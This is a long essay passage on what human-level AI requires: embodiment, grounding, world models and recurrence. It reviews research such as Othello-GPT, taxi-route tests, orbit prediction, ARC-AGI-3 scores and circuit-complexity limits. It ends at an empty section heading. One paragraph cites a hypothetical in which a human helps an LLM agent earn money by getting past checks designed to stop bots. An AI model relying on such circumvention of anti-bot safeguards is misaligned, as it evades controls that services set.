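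Tan and Jaiswal say that there is no agreed test for AGI, so recognising it will depend on a consensus among experts. They expect most discerning researchers to withhold recognition until an AI has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. Such a trial would be excellent evidence of flexibility, since the real world is unpredictable and requires timely responses. But this doesn't show that intelligence requires the ability to control a robot. An AI that managed a charity's accounts and correspondence for a year would also have to cope with surprises, without controlling a robot. Opinion has also shifted since 2023, when Tan and Jaiswal wrote that few people claimed AGI had arrived. Chen and colleagues now claim that it has, without appealing to robots.

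### Thinkers without bodies

Chalmers argues against the claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He makes the claim easier to defend by counting any one of outside input, sensory experience or picture-like representation as sensing, and by including the bodily senses. A "pure thinker", in his terms, is one that has never had any of these.

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a precursor to this example, the floating man. The man comes into existence fully grown and suspended in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought he would still be sure that he existed. Chalmers notes that the floating man has senses but isn't using them, so the pure thinker is a purer case of thinking without senses. The pure thinker could do mathematics and wonder what causes its thoughts, but it could not fully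 grasp what red or pain is, or know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers is unsure how much of our idea of space it could have.

He argues that if we can conceive of a pure thinker, one is possible unless something shows otherwise. He checks five theories for such a reason, which tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body or movement. Each theory has a weak version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them. Only the strong versions rule out a pure thinker, and he finds the weak ones much more plausible. For example, the concept of red probably involves vision, but it is hard to see why the concept of two must.

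His argument works best against the conceptual claim, and he admits that a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think. But evidence about humans is also limited. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) treats grounding as a requirement for any general intelligence, partly because people seem to build their concepts from bodily experience, but acknowledges that humans are the only example available.

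Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien that communicates with us by radio, and they think people would readily consider it intelligent. If the alien has a body on its own planet, the example shows only that we can recognise intelligence without seeing a body. If it has no body, the example relies on the same intuition as Chalmers's pure thinker.

Their other example, Stephen Hawking, was a real person, but he grew up able-bodied. He had walked, written by hand and coxed a rowing crew at Oxford before doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21. A critic who thinks intelligence develops through movement would therefore expect Hawking to have developed it before the disease paralysed him.

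### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan defend a middle position, that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Prediction, they say, needs no grounding, since LLMs imitate human writing well just by learning its patterns. The other three do need it:

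- *Motivation* needs some states to be better than others, and a system that only manipulates symbols has no way to rank them.
- *Understanding causes* needs an environment with consistent rules, in which the agent acts and finds out what changes.
- *Learning from experience* needs feedback from outside to tell the agent which results were good.

They argue that grounding is necessary but doesn't require a body or a physical environment. A chess program, for example, learns from wins and losses without touching a piece.

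One half of the conclusion is better supported than the other. To justify their definition, Ma and Narayanan argue that anything with the four properties would satisfy five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. That makes the four properties sufficient for intelligence. If a system without a body could have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body, so this half of the argument is valid.

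The argument shows at most that a system with all four properties is intelligent and that having all four requires grounding. It doesn't follow that intelligence requires grounding, because a system might be intelligent without having all four. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the five definitions, but this excludes only one alternative. They would need to show that intelligence is impossible without the properties that need grounding. They could instead define intelligence as having the four properties. Grounding would then be necessary by definition, but someone who thinks a system without motivation can be intelligent would have no reason to agree. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

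Ma and Narayanan's notion of grounding is also easy to satisfy. They count human ratings of an LLM's answers as grounded feedback, and they say that tools ground an LLM's conclusions. Nearly every deployed system has been trained on such ratings, and many have tools. Even if they are right that intelligence requires grounding in this sense, critics can't use that requirement to show that these systems are not intelligent.

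They finish by imagining an LLM agent that earns money online, for instance by selling code, with help from a cooperative human who transfers funds, proves identity and gets past checks designed to stop bots. All the ideas must come from the agent. The example is weaker than it looks because the agent has the use of the human's body. But a paralysed executive with an assistant is in much the same position, and nobody would credit the assistant with the executive's plans.

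### People who lack a sense or the power to move

People who never had the experience in question provide better evidence than Hawking does. The philosopher John Locke thought that people born blind could learn facts about colour by rote but could not understand it. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They asked blind and sighted adults to name the colours of common objects, and then to infer things such as whether two objects of the same kind would probably have the same colour.

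The blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects that none of them could have heard about. So the blind participants had missed some facts that sighted people learn by looking, but they had learned from conversation how colour works, which Locke thought was impossible.

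This is strong evidence that a person can reason about colour without seeing it, but weaker evidence about LLMs. People blind from birth can touch, hear and move, and Harnad could say that these abilities ground the words through which they learn about colour. Chalmers makes a similar point about the deafblind writer Helen Keller. She had touch, taste, smell and her bodily senses, and she was not born deaf or blind.

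Research on movement supports the same conclusion. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles but largely spares the senses. Many children with it never walk. *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy* (von Gontard, Zerres and colleagues, 2002) compared patients with their healthy siblings and with other children, and found that the patients' general intelligence was in the normal range. Some later studies of the most severe form have found cognitive difficulties, but children who can barely move or speak are hard to test.

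Unlike Hawking, these children had been weak since early childhood, so they are a counterexample to the claim that normal intelligence develops only through walking and exploring. But they could choose where to look, and most could speak and ask other people to move things, so they do not show that a mind could develop without any perception or any way of acting. If Chalmers is right that a person born without any senses would probably never think, no human case could show that.

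### What models learn from text and from images

LLMs can have less sensory experience than any thinking human, so they offer a more direct test of what text can teach. Chalmers describes studies in which the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues examined how models represent colours and directions. A model represents each colour word as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers compared how these points are arranged in models trained on images and models trained only on text, for example whether orange lies between red and yellow in both. The two arrangements were nearly the same. Sighted people wrote the text, and their use of colour words apparently preserves much of the structure of what they saw.

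A near match in structure may not be enough for a full grasp of a concept. Chalmers thinks that a person who knew how similar every colour is to every other, but had never seen one, would still lack the full concept of red. But it is hard to find an intellectual task that this person could not do, apart from identifying or imagining colours.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues found larger gaps between LLMs and people. They had LLMs rate thousands of words that people had already rated on many features. Some features had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others covered how much people experience the thing through sight, smell or another sense, or which part of the body they use to act on it. The models' ratings were closest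 to people's on the non-sensory features, less close on the sensory ones and least close on those involving movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features.

The improvement fits the view that seeing supplies something text leaves out. But the models trained on images also differed from the others in other ways, so images may not account for all of it. The study also measured only whether models rate words as people do, not whether they can reason about them. A model that misjudges how much people use their feet when dealing with a ladder may still correctly explain how to use one safely. The ratings do suggest that writers leave much bodily experience unsaid, which is close to what Tan and Jaiswal claimed about language.

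OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standard written exams with and without image input. Chalmers reports that the scores were usually equal or very similar, and that where the version with images did slightly better, the images might have contained information missing from the text. If sight were essential to the kind of thinking that law exams require, adding images should have helped more. The comparison is from 2023 and covers only one model, and accepting images is much less than having a body.

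Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, think that models need both external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, and internal embodiment, which involves the body's own states and drives. For instance, a tired or thirsty person perceives the same street differently from someone who is neither. They propose that developers model both kinds and the interaction between them, because present systems still struggle in physical and social situations. The proposal is based on how human bodies and brains work, not on an experiment showing that systems without internal states must fail. The case for it is strongest for understanding how people feel and how they will behave in a room together, and it is much less clear that modelling a state such as thirst would help with algebra.

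### What a body is needed for

Systems that combine vision, language and action can show which abilities carry over from text to a body. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a network already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on records of a robot arm at work. The resulting model, RT-2, produced movements as tokens, much as an LLM produces words. When someone asked the robot to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from several objects. Nobody had taught the robot about extinction, but what the model had learned from the web helped it choose. Its developers reported, however, that it did not learn new kinds of movement from the web and could only use the physical skills in its robot data in new ways.

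In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that let robots do chores such as putting away dishes in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. Most of its training examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other robots and the web. Knowledge from text and images transfers to a body more easily than Dreyfus's account of bodily skill would suggest, but physical skill still seems to depend on examples of bodies moving.

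A body may also make some things easier to learn. A toddler can test how objects fall whenever she wants, by dropping a spoon and then a feather. Ma and Narayanan cite work in which networks learned simple physical principles from images alone, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks machines could learn much of their common sense from video. But Ma and Narayanan concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient, and that bodily experience may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition. They also expect AI to reach intelligence first through embodiment. These are practical claims about how hard it is to learn without a body, and a trained network can be copied without repeating the learning.

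None of this evidence shows that a system needs a body to prove a theorem, write software or draft a contract. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says the lack of a body does not prove that an LLM merely manipulates symbols, but accepts that LLMs lack what human-like, experiential understanding would require. How much that matters depends on what the critic includes in human-level intelligence. A system that cannot move falls short if the term covers physical tasks such as cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. A critic who means only intellectual work still has to name a task that a system without a body could not do, and explain why secondhand knowledge of the world would not be enough.

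## World models

Someone who has never been to Venice can still work out that a delivery van would be of little use there. Critics often say that LLMs can't reason like this, because they have no world model. On this view, an LLM has learned which words tend to follow which, so it can repeat what people have written about the world but can't work out what would happen in a case nobody has described.

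This requirement changes more with its definition than any other in the debate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model. Three definitions matter for lack arguments:

- *"What if" answers.* A system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Chen and colleagues use this definition in their *Nature* comment.
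- *Internal state.* It has one if something inside it changes in step with some part of the world, and it uses that something to produce its output.
- *Reliable laws.* It has one if it has found a compact set of rules that gives correct predictions even in conditions unlike those it learned from.

It is possible to have some of the three without the rest. A sailor with good tide tables can say whether a boat would float at noon tomorrow. A harbour gate that opens and closes with a float has an internal state, the height of the float, that follows the water level. But only someone who knows that the gravity of the moon and the sun causes tides could predict the tides on a planet with two moons.

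### How each side can win by definition

Under the "what if" definition, "it lacks a world model" means "it cannot predict", so it can't explain why an LLM predicts badly. The definition also makes the claim easy to rebut, because current LLMs can say that a glass would probably break if it fell on a stone floor and that a pillow would not, so they have at least some world model. This would satisfy few critics, since they wanted to know what produces such answers.

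A critic can also make the claim that an AI lacks a world model true by definition, by requiring laws that are complete and never fail. People don't meet that standard. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball would travel in a straight line. People's mental maps are also unreliable. Many place Reno, Nevada, to the east of San Diego, California, when it is to the west. The laws in a world model therefore don't have to be perfect, but the critic has to say how good they must be.

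### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun has made the most detailed case that AI needs a world model and that LLMs are the wrong way to get one. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine with several modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state would change under different actions, and a cost module scores how bad each predicted outcome would be. An actor module then searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost, so the machine can reject a bad plan without trying it. The design also includes a short-term memory and a module that sets up the others for each task.

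LeCun thinks the world model should not predict every detail. In a video taken from a moving car, nobody could predict how each leaf on the roadside trees will flutter, but it is easy to predict that the road will continue. He therefore proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns the present scene and the later one into two lists of numbers, s₁ and s₂, and learns to predict the second list instead of the second picture. Training reduces this quantity:

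error = distance between s₂ and Pred(s₁, z)

Pred is the predictor, and z stands for whatever the present doesn't determine, such as which way a car will turn at a fork. The lists can include the road and omit the leaves. Training could make the error zero by turning every scene into the same list, so it needs a further rule that keeps the lists informative.

LeCun also argues against producing text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and the answer can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, the chance is about 37% for 100 tokens and below 1% for 500. But this result depends largely on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the answer can't recover. A model that writes a chain of thought can correct its earlier mistakes, and a coding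 agent can run its program and fix what fails.

LeCun's approach has produced results. In June 2025 Meta, where he then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then plan movements for arms in laboratories it had no data from, and it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in place in 65–80% of trials. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop world models at his own company. In September 2026 he was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

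V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a machine can plan by predicting in an abstract space, but it isn't evidence that LLMs lack such a space. An LLM has to output words, but training doesn't restrict the numbers in its middle layers to representing words, so they may come to represent the things the words describe.

### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question of necessity through mathematics. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action, in each state of the world, is to lead to each possible next state. Their theorem rests on assumptions about three things:

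- *The environment.* It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- *The goals.* A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*.
- *The agent's success.* For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent does at least half as well as possible.

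They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned. From its choices alone, they show how to recover the probabilities.

Suppose a robot works in a building where pressing a button brings the lift 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot the goal of pressing the button on ten separate visits and getting the lift either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. The two options begin with different actions, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.

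If *r* is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, and a perfect agent will choose that option. If *r* is 7, the chance of more than seven is only 38%, so the agent will switch to "at most seven". The observer can conclude from these choices alone that the button works about seven times in ten. More visits would give a more exact figure. The observer can build a model of the whole environment by doing the same for every state, action and result.

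An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, but Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate. If P is 0.8 and the agent does only half as well as possible, the error is at most 0.08 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.008 for goals of depth 10,001. Making the goals about a hundred times deeper therefore cuts the maximum error to a tenth. For rare events, the limit is large relative to the true probability. If P is 0.001, the error at depth 101 with the same performance can be about 0.006, six times the true probability, so an agent can do well without knowing much about such events.

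Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that aims only at the next state doesn't need a model. It can act perfectly even when the probabilities can't be recovered from its choices. They tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about success. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

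The theorem supports the claim that intelligence requires a world model, provided that intelligence includes success at many long goals. Because the requirement is mathematical, it applies to machines as much as to animals. The theorem also counts against Brooks's view that a robot can use the world as its own model, since the agent in the theorem can see the whole state of its world at every moment, and its choices must still contain information about what its actions will do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

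But the theorem is much less useful for showing that an AI falls short. A system that succeeds at enough long goals must have a world model in this sense, so a critic who says a system lacks one would have to show that it fails at many of these goals. Such failures would already show that the system isn't general, and saying that it lacks a world model would add nothing. A defender also can't use the theorem to credit an LLM with a world model without first showing that the LLM succeeds at these goals.

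The theorem also has little bearing on the other two definitions. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves a model exists in the agent's choices but doesn't prove that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's assumptions, much as Block's machine meets a behavioural definition of intelligence, but it would have no compact laws and nothing that resembled planning. So the theorem supports LeCun's claim that planning needs a model, but not his claim that the model needs its own module. Richens and colleagues still see it as a reason to build such modules, since no general agent can avoid learning a model anyway.

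### Othello-GPT

To test whether a network's internal state tracks its world, researchers need a world simple enough to check. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from lists of moves such as "A4". Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

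The network learned to make legal moves almost every time. A probe could predict from the network's internal activity whether a square was black, white or empty, with about 98% accuracy. Li and colleagues then changed that activity so that the probe's output matched a slightly different board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The change reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

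This is strong evidence that the network had an internal state and used it. Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments may be circular, because expecting a system to respond sensibly to a change in its model already assumes that it has a causal model. But Othello-GPT's output could have stayed the same or become nonsensical, and either result would have counted against the claim.

Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, which left open how much of their result came from the probe rather than the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe worked if it classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of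 Llama and Qwen. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

So training on sequences of symbols can produce an internal state that represents more than the symbols. That refutes the general argument that a next-token predictor cannot have a world model. The result doesn't show how well an LLM models anything else, and a board with 64 squares and exact rules is about as easy to model as a world could be.

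### A ring road with five junctions

A system can keep track of its world well enough to give good answers most of the time and still have the wrong model of it. For example, suppose a town has five junctions on a ring road, and a driver going clockwise passes A, B, C, D and E before returning to A. A program gives directions as a series of "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" moves, ending with "stop". Its directions would be right for a ring with a sixth junction, F, between E and A.

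The program chooses the shortest route on its own map, and avoids F if two routes are equally long. The driver reaches the right place in 18 of the 20 possible trips from one junction to another. On the other two, from A to E and from E to A, the program gives one move too many. Over all 20 trips it gives 56 instructions, of which 54 are correct if "stop" counts as correct only at the destination and a move counts as correct if the road exists. The program therefore scores 96% for its next instruction, even though one of the junctions on its map does not exist.

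Now suppose the road between B and C closes and the program takes this into account. Every trip between A or B and the other three junctions must then use the road between E and A, where the map is wrong, so all 12 of these trips fail. The share of trips that end in the right place drops from 90% to 40%.

A tester could find the fault without closing a road, by checking whether the program gives the same directions from the same place. A driver who reaches A from B gets the correct directions to D, but one who reaches A from E gets different directions, because the program treats that driver as being at F.

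### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran tests of this kind on a real street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on directions for journeys through this network, but not on the map itself. They trained some models only on the shortest route between two points, and another on random routes.

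The researchers checked whether each next turn was legal and also used two stricter tests. The same-place test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. The different-places test checks whether it finds the continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. The researchers also forced the models to take random detours.

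| Result | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same-place test | 10% | 50% |
| Different-places test | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

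On its normal task, 97% of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. But this performance depended on staying on routes like those in its training data. Despite this weakness, a probe could identify the model's location most of the time, which again shows that a successful probe guarantees little.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a map from the directions given by the model trained on random routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that passed over others. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct directions, and the map reconstructed from those was much closer to the real one. Yet this model also coped well with detours, so the reconstruction alone exaggerates how badly it would do at giving directions. The random routes probably explain much of its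 advantage with detours, though it was also larger and trained on more data.

The study also tested some LLMs of the time on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 21% on this equivalent of the same-place test.

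### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and also applies to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also found the law that explains them.

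Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a few examples fit many different rules, so how the model fills in the rest shows what it has learned. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should fill in Newtonian forces.

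It did not. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the transformer's answers. In the true law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the program was given answers from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

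In the same study, the researchers also trained networks to state the board in Othello. The networks often gave a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the true one, so they had apparently recovered only as much of the board as they needed for legal moves. Learning to predict moves still helped with another task. A transformer that had done so could learn to say which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

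*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the orbit experiment caused much of the failure. The transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the input didn't show which positions were close together. It learned only a blurred map of space, which wasn't good enough to work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

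They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the result reversed, and the probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough because they give the planet's current position and velocity, which in Newton's theory determine where it goes next.

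So a transformer can come to represent Newtonian forces, and the original result doesn't show a limit on this kind of network. However, Liu and colleagues chose the window of two because they already knew Newton's theory. The network with the longer window also predicted the orbits more accurately, so the network that represented the deeper law was not the better predictor. They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, which should also capture the mechanism. They speculate that only a system that captures the mechanism could cope with conditions very different from its training, but they did not test this in their work on orbits.

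Both studies are more relevant to whether AI can discover scientific laws than to whether it has human-level intelligence, because nobody before Newton, including Kepler, knew the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three general-purpose LLMs, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three did poorly. The models were given a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, but were not told that the 10 numbers were forces. It would help to know how many physicists could pass the same test.

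### ARC-AGI-3

Unfamiliar games are a fairer test of whether a system can build a model of something new, because people can play them too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released such a test in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and sees what changes. The player gets no instructions or explanation of how to win. According to *VISTA* (2026), the player has to infer the objects' roles, the rules by which they change, any hidden states and the possible goals. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

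The foundation lists modelling as one of four abilities that the games test, alongside exploration, setting goals and planning. It suspects that companies' training data covered its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used those puzzles' colour code correctly although the prompt never mentioned it. The new set has 135 games, according to *Schema* (2026), and the foundation has published only 25 of them.

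The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a first-time human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level, up to 115%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. A low score can therefore mean that the system never learned how the game works, or that it learned slowly.

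People can solve all the games. AI scores rose quickly during 2026, as the foundation reported in its April revision of the paper, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026):

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March release, rescored in April | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 September | 62.7% |
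| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 3 September | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model what the screen shows, controls which parts of earlier turns the model can still see, and sends the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses it for comparisons. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. OpenAI had already found that such choices affect scores, and in July it published a post titled "How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark", which *DiG-bench* (2026) cites.

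The two scores in September came from the same network on the same day, so the gap of 37 points reflects the software around it. A player who forgets what a key did ten turns ago will play badly, however good they are at working out rules, so the lower score can't show that the network was unable to build a model of the games. The higher score can't be credited to the network alone either, since it also depended on having the right software. The higher score is the better guide to what the product can do, while the lower is more useful for comparing one company's network with another's.

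The difference also affects where to look for the world model. *Schema* studies agents that work out a program to describe an unfamiliar environment. Part of such an agent's world model is then code outside the network, which anyone can run and compare with the environment. A researcher who probed only the network might miss it.

Near-human efficiency on games that a system has not seen is good evidence that it can work out new rules and use them to plan. Under the "what if" definition, that ability counts as having a world model of the games. But the games are small, nothing in them changes until the player moves, and the foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A critic can still argue that the system lacks a reliable model of something larger or less orderly, such as a busy kitchen or a company's finances, but would need to say what the system will get wrong there and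 check that most people get it right.

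## Recurrence

Other critics focus on how a network is wired rather than what it represents. In a feedforward network, activity passes through a series of layers from input to output and never returns to an earlier layer. In a recurrent network, some activity does return, so what the network did a moment ago affects what it does next. Brains have many recurrent loops. These critics argue that intelligence requires recurrence and that a transformer has none.

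Recurrence has the clearest structural definition of all the candidates. Anyone with a diagram of a network can check whether a path through its connections leads back to where it started. They don't have to judge how intelligent the network is, so there is little risk of circular reasoning. Showing that intelligence requires recurrence is much harder.

### Where a transformer loops

A transformer produces each token by what *Solve the Loop* (2026) calls "a fixed feed-forward computation". A network with 80 layers uses all 80 whether it is producing the next word of a nursery rhyme or the answer to a hard sum. The only loop is outside the network, where software feeds each token back in as input.

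Chalmers calls this a limited form of recurrence. He says one underlying problem is that feedforward systems lack internal states that persist over time. A transformer reuses some earlier activity, since attention at a new position draws on numbers the network computed at previous positions. But layer 10 can draw only on what layer 9 produced, so a result from the top layers can get back to the bottom ones only through the chosen token. The software could also recompute all the stored numbers from the text, so the text is all the system needs to carry forward.

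A critic can therefore object that the loop, in which the model reads its own output, is too narrow. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the activity in a single layer consists of thousands of numbers per token. This objection doesn't assume its conclusion, because we can count bits without deciding whether the system thinks. A critic who says only that real thought uses a different kind of loop is arguing in a circle, unless they can describe that kind of loop without mentioning thought.

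Each token carries little information, but a model can write thousands of tokens, and read them back, before it answers, so together they can carry a lot. The critic still has to name something people can do for which this loop is inadequate.

### What one pass can compute

Computer scientists have studied what a transformer can do without the loop by comparing it to a circuit. A circuit is a network of simple gates that take 0s and 1s as input and output a 0 or a 1. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, even if others happen in parallel.

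A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of the following kind can solve it:

- Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number, as in a majority vote.
- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because the number of layers is fixed and circuits of fixed depth can do the arithmetic in each layer. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which is realistic. They suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that lets developers train transformers on huge amounts of text. The network processes all positions at once, and any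 design that does so may have a similar limit.

### Following a ball under cups

Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2. If you follow the ball one swap at a time, it goes to position 2, then 3, then 1, then 2. This method takes one step per swap, so a thousand swaps would take a thousand steps.

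Several people could share the work and finish sooner. One works out the combined effect of the first two swaps, which move the cup in position 1 to 3, the cup in 2 to 1 and the cup in 3 to 2. Another works out the last two swaps, which have the same effect. Someone then combines the results and finds that the ball goes from 1 to 3 and then to 2. Pairing up results like this takes two rounds for four swaps, three for eight and ten for 1,024.

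The number of rounds still grows, though slowly. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows at this rate and they have a reasonable number of gates, each with two inputs. It contains everything in TC⁰. To track any list of swaps in one pass, a transformer would need a method whose depth doesn't grow at all.

With two cups there is such a method, because it only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, note that other games with fewer than five cups may also have shortcuts, so three cups illustrate the idea but are not a hard case. With five or more, tracking the swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other problem in NC¹ can be converted into one about swaps. A fixed-depth method for five cups would therefore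 give one for every problem in NC¹.

Most experts believe that no such method exists, which would mean that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, but nobody has proved it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes even one problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

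The limit also concerns lists of unlimited length. If each layer of a network did one round of pairing, 20 layers could handle more than a million swaps. So the theorem does not explain why a model fails on a short list.

Models can fail even on short lists. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tested nine models on text descriptions of ten swaps of three cups. When the models had to answer immediately, they were right 31–35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When they were told to think step by step first, their accuracy rose to 62–100%, and the models trained to reason at length before answering all scored 100%. A deep network has more than enough depth to track ten swaps of three cups in one pass, so the low scores reflect what these networks had learned to do rather than a limit set by their depth.

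Writing out the steps helps only if the steps are right. Liu and Lee showed models videos in which three identical cups changed places five times. People find this easy, but every existing model Liu and Lee tested did about as well as guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, listed swaps that looked plausible, but some of them had never happened. The models did no better with two cups, even though the theory allows an easy shortcut there. When Liu and Lee trained a model to write down the path of each object, its accuracy rose above 90%.

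### What chain of thought adds

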